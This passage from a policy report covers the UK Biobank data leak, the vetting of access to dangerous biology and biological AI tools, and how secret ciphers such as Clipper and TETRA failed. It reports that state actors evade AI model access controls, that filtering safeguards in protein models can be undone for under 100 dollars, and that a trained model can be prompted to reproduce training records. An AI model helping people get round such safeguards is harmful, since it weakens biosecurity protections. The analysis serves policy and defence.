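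The Oversight Committee that UK Biobank set up reported in June on how the data leaked. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login, exported data and listed them for sale. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee used a registered researcher's account to do the same. The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed identifiers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but when UK Biobank obtained a copy of the dataset, it matched a different project led from a hospital in Shanghai.

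These accounts come largely from the institutions under investigation, and the committee warned that UK Biobank had little chance to verify them. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the listings, which Alibaba removed quickly. The sellers could evidently supply data, though, because a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real participant data from one of them.

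### Which controls failed

The most serious failure was the lack of an output check. UK Biobank had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers needed to download their own results, and the platform didn't check the contents of those files. A user could alter the supplied data, save them as a new file and download it. A rule, backed by training, was the only safeguard against this. A human checker would very likely have stopped a file with hundreds of thousands of rows, each describing one person.

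Control over people also failed. UK Biobank had checked the registered researchers, but in at least two of the cases somebody else was using their accounts, which better vetting of applicants would not have prevented. Any scheme that grants access through a password has this weakness, including schemes for AI models. A guarded room makes impersonation harder, since an impostor has to get past a badge reader and a camera.

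In this case, an honest researcher's willingness to report colleagues did more to reveal the listings than technical monitoring did. The company that runs the platform monitors it for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after the event. An independent expert appointed by the committee noted that none of UK Biobank's controls for spotting exposed data picked up the listings, and that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off.

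Two controls worked better. Removing direct identifiers limited the harm, although the Guardian's test is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. UK Biobank could also trace screenshots to particular projects by comparing the leaked records with its own systems, which gave investigators a starting point. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that the approved studies were shams, so project reviewers would have had no reason to refuse the proposals.

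The punishments fell mainly on institutions. UK Biobank banned the three hospitals linked to the listings, as well as the China-Japan Union Hospital, which had collaborated with Beijing Chao-Yang. It may revisit the bans on China-Japan Union and Beijing Chao-Yang. It also required the Second Xiangya Hospital to close all its approved projects, including those of colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Punishing a whole hospital gives it a strong motive to supervise its staff. This is less targeted than the American threat of prison for individuals, though the UK's data protection regulator has opened a criminal enquiry into whether a third party committed an offence.

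### Closing and reopening the platform

On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone and stopped accepting new applications. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them about the shutdown and expected to reopen the platform in early May. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and funded projects that had stalled mid-analysis.

The plan then slipped several times. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced a phased reopening from September. He told researchers that they would not be able to download any results at first, that a manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and that he hoped to have an automated one by early 2027. He extended every project by six months. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, researchers could return only once outside security experts and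 the public bodies that supply health records were satisfied.

Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. By then, honest researchers had lost more than half a year because of a handful of people at a few institutions.

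SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that returning researchers will face tighter rules, with mandatory two-factor authentication, a 15-minute inactivity timeout and limits on data transfers. Two-factor authentication should stop a stranger with a stolen password, but it does much less to stop an account holder from sharing both the password and the code. Collins also allowed access only to researchers and institutions that have completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects. Some remain barred because they have not removed participant data from private code repositories.

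UK Biobank's committee asked for more far-reaching changes, including a dedicated security team, audits of whether institutions have deleted their downloads, and a review of heavier sanctions for researchers. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets expectations for how services make genomic data available to approved users. The guidance focuses on the Five Safes framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework, so the guidance will help only if someone tests how a service answers each of the framework's questions.

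### Downloads against secure settings

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was ending downloads of participant-level data, because this repairs a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust". The GitHub exposures support this view. UK Biobank can't easily confirm that a researcher has deleted a copy, and about 1,200 projects still had downloads in April 2026.

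The sale listings are a reason for some caution about that argument, because UK Biobank believes those data came from the secure platform, not from old downloads. A platform that lets users take away any file labelled as results is only slightly better than a download link. Most of a secure platform's protection comes from checking files before they leave, which is also the expensive part. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to buy an automated system that uses AI to decide which files may leave.

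Keeping data in one place has other drawbacks. Medical imaging researchers objected to the move in 2024 because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank had to grant exemptions, which about 200 institutions hold. A central platform also lets the data holder stop every study at once, as happened in April, whereas a team with its own copy doesn't depend on the platform.

Checking may not work at all for some research outputs. UK Biobank's committee warned that if a researcher trains an AI model on participants' records, someone could later prompt the model to reproduce them. The trained model is a legitimate result of the research, and a checker would find no rows of personal data in the file.

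## Can dangerous biology be shared only with vetted people?

A gatekeeper for dangerous biology has much less room for error than one for health records, because a leaked method for making a pathogen more dangerous could harm people anywhere, not just the person a record describes. US officials faced this problem in 2011, when an advisory board wanted two bird flu studies released in full only to people who needed them.

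### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu was then devastating bird populations. It had infected few people and didn't spread between them, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, both funded by the US government, each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common animal model for human flu. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the teams submitted papers to Science and Nature.

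US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board thought the security risks outweighed possible benefits such as better vaccines and closer monitoring of wild birds. The board would accept publication if the information needed to repeat the experiments was left out.

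*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that certain authorised researchers would still get all the details. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the chair explained that the board didn't mean to cut off anyone with a legitimate need to know. In this report's terms, the board was proposing two access tiers, with a redacted paper for the public and a complete one for vetted readers.

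Opposition grew quickly. On 30 December the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic flu, under which countries share virus samples and expect a share of the benefits. In January, flu researchers began a 60-day pause on this work. In February, after a WHO meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers.

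The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

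### Why nobody built the second tier

Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Such an agency would have had to decide which flu laboratories and health ministries around the world qualified, and then deal with any leak in a country where it had no authority. *One Study, Two Paths* adds that classifying or controlling the research might have weakened cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

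The reversal had other causes too. NIH, the US agency that funds most public medical research, said the board had considered new and clarified information in the manuscripts, advice from flu experts, unpublished data on the disease, and security information. The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote that the decision had "kicked the can down the road", according to CTV News. Fouchier had told the March meeting about a further finding, and Osterholm wanted the board to review that work next.

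The case is therefore good evidence that a holder can't set up restricted sharing at the last minute, but poor evidence about how well such sharing works, because nobody tried it. If the government had had a list of approved readers and a willing agency in December, it could have followed the board's first recommendation while the scientific argument continued. That would probably have delayed the spread of the details. It would not have kept them secret indefinitely, because many flu laboratories had a reasonable claim to see them and no one could retrieve the text if a reader was careless with it. Redaction also couldn't undo Fouchier's announcement that the experiment could be done.

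A more recent case supports the view that the missing channel mattered. A study published in Science tested whether biological AI tools could disguise dangerous genetic sequences from the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The team judged some of its data and software too risky to release openly. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, set up tiered access to them. The arrangement shows that a journal can publish a study while somebody else controls access to its sensitive data and software. It is still unknown how well the arrangement keeps out a determined impostor.

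Another remedy is to review research while it is under way, which leaves time to plan who may read the results. The board first saw the bird flu papers when they were ready to print. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the day before the board's reversal, the US government announced a policy requiring agencies to review the risks of research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

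### Checking the people who handle pathogens

The United States vets access to dangerous organisms through the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins but doesn't control papers about them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the list.

A laboratory must register with either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It declares which agents it will hold and where, names the people who will have access, and appoints an official responsible for following the rules. Inspectors can check the premises. Scientists normally get access through a registered organisation, which is a serious obstacle for anyone working alone.

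Each person with access also needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The applicant supplies personal details and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and security records for legal grounds to refuse, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected involvement in terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

The assessment can find a problem that some authority has already recorded, but not a grievance or plan that the applicant has kept private. It also provides little information about someone who changes after passing.

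The standard example of this danger is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, had prepared and mailed them alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. It found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The spores were genetically similar to those in a flask Ivins was responsible for, which was consistent with their having come from it but did not prove that they had. The council did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

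If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert whose job gave him a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Congress created the present risk assessment after the attacks, but a records check would probably have passed a long-serving government scientist with no convictions. Since 2012 the programme has required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to judge staff's suitability before granting access and to keep watching for problems afterwards. This relies more on knowing people over time than on searching records, but it depends on colleagues noticing and reporting problems.

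Employers can also support misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help enhancing dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls", yet it argued that safe access needs evidence from institutions about who is a legitimate user. Such evidence helps against a lone impostor, but much less when the institution itself supports the misuse.

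### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

Biological AI tools are programs trained on biological data to predict or design things such as the shape of a protein. Many pose little danger, but others, though built to develop vaccines or gene therapies, could help someone design a more harmful virus. Carter and Butchello's framework, published in January 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sets four risk levels. The checks on users depend on the risk level and on whether they get the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or only a hosted version.

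| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predictor of whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Design tool for one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identified, legitimate users |
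| 4, high | Model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Carter and Butchello lower the user checks by one level when a tool is hosted, because the host keeps control over the tool and its users.

In the lightest check, a developer would confirm an email address or phone number and look for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer would also verify the applicant's identity through a call or an official document, and look for publications, conference talks or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. The developer could also require a training course if a suitable one exists. For a specific project, the developer would check plans and funding documents, and might contact a colleague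 at the applicant's institution.

These checks are adapted from those used by companies that make synthetic DNA, but they are lighter than the companies' checks on high-risk orders, which often include signed approval from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello defend the lighter checks because an AI tool supplies only information, and a user would still have to make something physical. They suggest more oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

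Independent researchers fare better under this scheme than under the Select Agent Program. Published work could qualify them for a hosted version of even the most dangerous class of tool, but getting the full model at level 4 would be much harder because most of the suggested evidence comes from a funder or an employer.

The framework's main weakness is that it relies on developers to choose the risk level. A developer is supposed to consider how the tool could be misused, whether it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, how widely it generalises and whether it relies on new experimental data. A good assessment also requires knowledge of how weapons programmes work, and Carter and Butchello accept that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money to do one. Developers who want to publish openly also have a motive to choose a low level. The framework draws on six case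 studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop, so it is well grounded in practitioners' experience, but no trial has measured whether its checks reduce misuse.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The second proposal applies restrictions earlier, to the data a tool learns from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper in Science, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, details the levels and their controls. Higher levels add controls to those required at lower levels.

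| Level | Data covered | Entry condition | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General genetic and protein data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Activity logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware login keys, watermarks in the data |
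| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the proposed use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access | Facial recognition, a record of where data came from |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure environment like those that hold health records, and staff would check the results for dangerous biology as well as private information. Any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, because anyone who removed it would have much of what it had learned from that data.

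Several of these safeguards are not ready, so BDL-3 and BDL-4 depend partly on technology that still has to be built. Bloomfield and colleagues note that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that it may be impossible to mask sensitive data durably while researchers work on them. Existing secure environments handle statistical work well but are unproven for very large AI training runs.

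The legal design is more developed. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for classifying new data. Lead scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would cover both private and government-funded laboratories, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The proposal is a response to experience with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to decide on a request and applicants have little chance of appeal. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious, ongoing outbreak, although that is when the most people will want the data and mistakes are most likely.

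Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The papers describe a more general endorsement of data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, so the scientists who signed didn't necessarily agree to these five levels.

### Tools and data that are already public

Access controls don't affect copies that people already have. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight. CSIS adds that only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards. NTI's framework can't retrieve a released model, and the data levels apply only to new data, so both proposals leave most existing models and data unaffected.

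Academic promotion makes the problem harder to solve. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who serves on promotion committees, argues that universities reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and that most committees wouldn't value a managed release the same way. A laboratory that followed NTI's advice would pay for years to host the tool and vet users, and might get less credit than if it had released the tool openly.

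Keeping future tools closed may not be enough either. *ReproBAIT* (2026) found that AI coding agents could rebuild some published biological tools from public descriptions when given the training resources, though they did not clearly succeed on the hardest task. Withholding a tool's code therefore gives less protection than it used to. Data from new and expensive laboratory work are harder to replace, which is a reason to prefer the data levels to controls on models alone.

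The objection is strongest against any claim that tiers would contain what biological AI can do today. It is weaker against using tiers for the few future tools and datasets that add a new danger. RAND, a US research institute, recommends managed access as one of several layers of defence, alongside screening of DNA orders, early detection and rapid response. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, points out that information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

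### Leaving the dangerous part out of training

Developers can also remove dangerous data before training and then release the model to everyone. This is a partial alternative to vetting, since nobody has to decide who is trustworthy. For this reason, Evo 2's developers left genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of the model's training data.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported how well the method works. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models of different sizes, some on a full collection of protein sequences and some on the same collection without viral proteins. They compared the models on tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects a protein.

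Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly weakened predictions about viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, with a wide margin of error (13 to 60 per cent). On other proteins, they improved about 99 per cent as much. In the largest models, however, most of the loss came from a single virus family, so the filter's effect varied more across viruses than is clear from the average.

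The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for under 80 dollars of computing, even for the largest model. That excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. AISI described filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable".

Earlier work on language models had been more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered a model's training data, and AISI described the result as over ten times better at resisting harmful retraining than safeguards added later. Those later safeguards are very weak, so a defence ten times better can still be weak. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the protection from filtering would cost less than 100 dollars, given a suitable dataset.

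The experiment does give the data levels some support. Removing data on one group of viruses had little effect on the models' performance on others, which suggests that a model needs data on a virus family to perform well on it. If so, withholding new data could matter. The support is indirect because the team removed protein sequences, whereas the upper data levels mainly concern measurements of what viruses can do. The tests also measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and covered only one type of model.

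Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to models or data. They published their own findings but withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the code for reversing the filter. They also mention a related technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of a model. A developer could then release the model without that part to everybody and reserve the complete version for trusted users, which would again require vetting.

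### Scientists in poorer countries

Vetting by institution favours people from institutions the gatekeeper has heard of. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A capable virologist at a small public laboratory may have no grant, few publications in well-known journals and an email address from a free provider. An automated check would flag each of these. GISAID, an international database of flu genomes, already requires an institutional email address.

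Their main answer is hosted access. Someone who can't afford the computers to run a large model could use it through a website, and NTI's lighter checks for hosted tools would admit more people. That is an advantage over an open release that only well-equipped laboratories can use. But hosted access doesn't help scientists whose credentials the host rejects, and those it accepts depend on a foreign host that can close the service, as UK Biobank did to its researchers.

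Carter and Butchello also recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than software alone, to judge applications. A reviewer can call a laboratory director or accept a sensible explanation for a missing document. But a skilled impostor can make up such an explanation, and careful review in many languages costs money that small developers don't have. Funders could pay for shared platforms to do this work, which would also mean applicants didn't have to prove themselves to each developer separately.

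Poorer laboratories would find the upper data levels harder to use. Hardware keys and secure computing cost money, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect usage fees to help fund the secure platform even if Congress pays to build it. They want every country with significant biological research to adopt similar rules, partly so that dangerous work doesn't move to places without them. Laboratories in countries that can't run such a system could then lose access altogether.

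Excluding them would also weaken disease control. A country with an outbreak in its poultry may be the first to see a dangerous change in the virus, so its scientists need to know what to look for. The WHO's objection in 2011 reflected the fact that flu surveillance relies on countries sharing samples with foreign laboratories. A country has less reason to send samples if its own scientists can't read what others learn from them.

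## When does secrecy fail as proof of safety?

A restriction that keeps material from attackers also keeps it from people who could check its holder's claims. Codemakers faced this problem long before virologists or AI companies did. Governments and firms have often offered the public secret ciphers (methods of scrambling messages) and said they were strong. Once outsiders could test the ciphers, some of those claims held up and others proved badly wrong.

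### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system should not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Another is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. A key is a short secret value, such as a number or a phrase, that determines how the cipher scrambles a particular message.

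The principle exists because a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. If an enemy captures a key, the army issues a new one, and only messages sent under the old key are exposed. If the enemy captures a machine whose security depends on a secret design, the army has to invent another machine and deliver it to every unit. Sooner or later the enemy will get a machine. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering (working out a design by studying the finished product) as ways a design gets out.

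Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher's designer to assume that the opponent knows the method. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that the designer may still keep the method secret, though people often take the principle to mean that every cipher must be public. A secret cipher can therefore be excellent, but an outsider can't tell it from a poor one, so its secrecy is no evidence of its strength.

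Locksmiths had a similar argument thirty years earlier. In 1851 A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith visiting London for the Great Exhibition, picked a well-regarded Chubb lock. He then picked a Bramah lock that had been in the maker's window for decades, with a prize for anyone who could open it. This took him about 51 hours over 16 days. Some people objected that discussing the weaknesses of locks in public would teach burglars. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which drew on Hobbs's material, replied that burglars already knew more than anyone could teach them, and that honest buyers needed to know what they were buying.

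The reply is persuasive about buyers but slightly oversimplifies the risk from burglars, since some burglars are beginners and few householders change their locks as soon as they read of a flaw. Hobbs showed that the Bramah lock could be picked, but it took him 16 days, and a burglar rarely has that long to work undisturbed.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. In April 1993 the government announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them.

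Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The sending chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one and put the result and its serial number into a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). A wiretapper could open the LEAF with a master key common to all the chips, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their halves. With both halves, the wiretapper could decrypt the temporary key and then the call. To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

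The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and the government classified it as secret. Cryptographers asked why anyone should trust it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited eleven outside experts to examine the cipher. They had to obtain a security clearance and report their findings publicly without disclosing how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the other five published their conclusions in July.

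In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that a full evaluation of the cipher would have taken many person-years. They had two three-day meetings, about a month apart, with individual work in between. They therefore concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff.

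Skipjack's reviewers considered two kinds of attack. A brute-force attack tries every possible key. Skipjack had 80-bit keys and the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the public American cipher of the time, had 56-bit keys, so Skipjack had 2^24 times as many keys to try. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, each extra bit adds eighteen months of protection, and 24 extra bits add 36 years. A shortcut attack exploits a weakness in the cipher to find the key faster, and the reviewers saw no significant risk of one. They also concluded that Skipjack's strength didn't depend on secrecy, since their analysis assumed an attacker who knew the whole algorithm.

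Brickell and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the algorithm secret. Publishing it would reveal design techniques that the NSA also used to protect classified information, and it would let a manufacturer build devices that worked with Clipper phones but had no working LEAF. So the government wanted the secrecy to preserve its ability to listen, and callers didn't need it for their privacy.

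### Sixty-five thousand tries

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories. The NSA lent him a newer version of the technology, a card that plugged into a computer, and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. He had no access to the secret cipher. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze asked how the device made sure that a user sent a genuine LEAF.

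The LEAF was 128 bits long: 32 for the serial number, 80 for the encrypted temporary key and 16 for a checksum, a short number calculated from other data to show whether anyone has altered that data. The receiving chip didn't know the sender's permanent key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the LEAF contained the right temporary key. Blaze confirmed this by experiment. The card rejected a LEAF if he changed any single bit or reused it from an earlier session.

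But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real LEAF. The receiving device would accept it, and Skipjack would still encrypt the conversation. An investigator who opened the false LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

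Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds to test each string, so the average attack, at 65,536 tries, would take about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need under 45 seconds. Forty-two minutes is too long to wait to start a phone call, but the delay would matter much less for email or stored files. Blaze credits the first published hint of the attack to Ken Shirriff, who had raised the possibility in an internet newsgroup that January. Blaze also described simpler methods for two users who both wanted to cheat. For example, the receiver could generate a new LEAF and feed it to their own device, so the sender never had to transmit one.

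These methods defeated only the government's access, which Skipjack's secrecy was supposed to protect, and Blaze did this without learning the secret algorithm. They did not let an eavesdropper read anyone's messages.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994) said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could nullify the access feature with enough time and trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something easier, such as a different encryption device. That is a fair point, and it resembles the defence of the Bramah lock. But the first point is awkward for the government, because it means officials knew the system's main selling point had a limit, and the public learned about that limit from Blaze.

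A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the same search on the same card to about five years on average, but the LEAF had no spare room for it. The designers would have had to make the LEAF longer or take bits from its other contents, and Blaze expected a longer LEAF to require changes to everything from the chips to the communication protocols. Kerckhoffs's reason applies here too, since the flaw was in the design and no change of keys could fix it.

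NSA staff briefed the five reviewers on the LEAF, the faulty part of the system, and the reviewers extended their review to the whole system because they recognised that its security depended on more than the cipher. Their published report, however, covers only the cipher, Skipjack, and leaves everything else to a final report. Two years after Blaze's paper, Bill Stewart (1996) complained on a mailing list that the final report had never appeared. That is one participant's remark, not an official record, but it fits the government's loss of interest in Clipper by then. The public therefore had an expert opinion that the cipher was sound, but no independent opinion on whether the system would work as the government intended.

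In his later account, Blaze argues that Clipper would probably have collapsed even without his attack, because a central store of everyone's keys was an attractive target and the special chips cost far more than encryption in software. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on Clipper.

### What public analysis added

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had a draft of *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) ready the next day, after what they called several hours of analysis.

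Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. Cryptographers often attack a version with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), a longer version of a 1999 paper, describes an attack on 31 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. The attack was far from practical, because it took about 2^78 steps and the attacker had to obtain the encryptions of billions of chosen messages. It also didn't work against all 32 rounds, so the reviewers' verdict on the full cipher had held.

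Skipjack combines pieces of data with a simple operation called XOR, which it performs 320 times for each block. The cryptographers also found that if they removed just three of those operations, they could break the altered cipher in seconds on a personal computer. Nobody used that version, so no real message was at risk. The 1993 answer of "no significant risk" was correct, but it didn't show that such a small change to the design would have made the cipher insecure.

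Part of this difference comes from timing, not the reviewers' access. The attack on 31 rounds eliminates wrong keys by finding combinations of inputs and outputs that the correct key could never produce. Cryptographers had used related ideas before, but had no general method for applying them to so many rounds. A single review can test a design only against the methods its reviewers know, whereas researchers can test a published design again whenever someone invents a new method.

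### TETRA radios

Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA), a European standard for two-way radios, shows what can happen when nobody outside the trusted circle reports at all. Police forces and other emergency services use it, and according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST*, critical infrastructure in more than 100 countries depends on it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which created TETRA, published the standard but kept the ciphers secret.

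This was a credentialed scheme like those biologists now propose for dangerous data. According to *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Meijer and Bokslag, 2023), the slides for a talk, only "bona fide" parties could get the ciphers, after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Manufacturers then had to protect the ciphers inside their radios, in hardware or in software designed to resist extraction. A manufacturer's engineer could study a cipher, but the agreement would have made it very difficult to warn the public about a flaw.

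Midnight Blue, the Dutch security firm where Meijer and Bokslag work, recovered TETRA's ciphers by reverse engineering. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) call their paper, *All cops are broadcasting*, the first public in-depth security analysis of TETRA. The most striking of the five vulnerabilities they found was in TEA1, a cipher intended for easy export, which takes an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion keys to try. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that the researchers found a key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. An attacker could then listen to the radio traffic or transmit false messages, including commands to industrial machinery.

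Users couldn't protect themselves by changing their keys, because TEA1 would shrink the new key as well. Midnight Blue calls the reduction a deliberate backdoor. In journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, an ETSI representative said that export-control rules had constrained the design of the ciphers. Both explanations could be true, since a designer might weaken a cipher on purpose to satisfy an export rule. Either way, a power company that read the public standard could not discover that its radios offered 32 bits of protection.

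The secrecy also probably did not keep out the most capable adversaries. Meijer and Bokslag think these adversaries probably had the specifications already, through theft or through manufacturers in their own countries. This is an informed guess, but it is plausible because an intelligence service can pressure a local radio manufacturer far more easily than an independent researcher can. If they are right, the rules mainly excluded people who would have reported flaws.

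Midnight Blue told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about the flaws in December 2021 and announced them publicly in July 2023, which gave manufacturers and users about a year and a half to prepare. It later released its own working versions of the ciphers. ETSI introduced three new ciphers in 2022, each with a 192-bit key, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms*. It is unclear from the dates whether the private warning prompted this. The new ciphers' publication in 2024 was the bigger change, because any cryptographer can now look for flaws in them.

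But new ciphers protect only the people whose equipment uses them. Zetter pointed out in the interview that operators of pipelines, railways and power grids often can't afford to add their own encryption, and can't switch to the stronger cipher reserved for European emergency services. Publication revealed a danger that many of these operators couldn't quickly remove.

### Secrecy as delay

A government keeps a weapon design secret to delay others from building the weapon, not to reassure the public. The evidence from nuclear history is mixed on how well secrecy achieves that delay.

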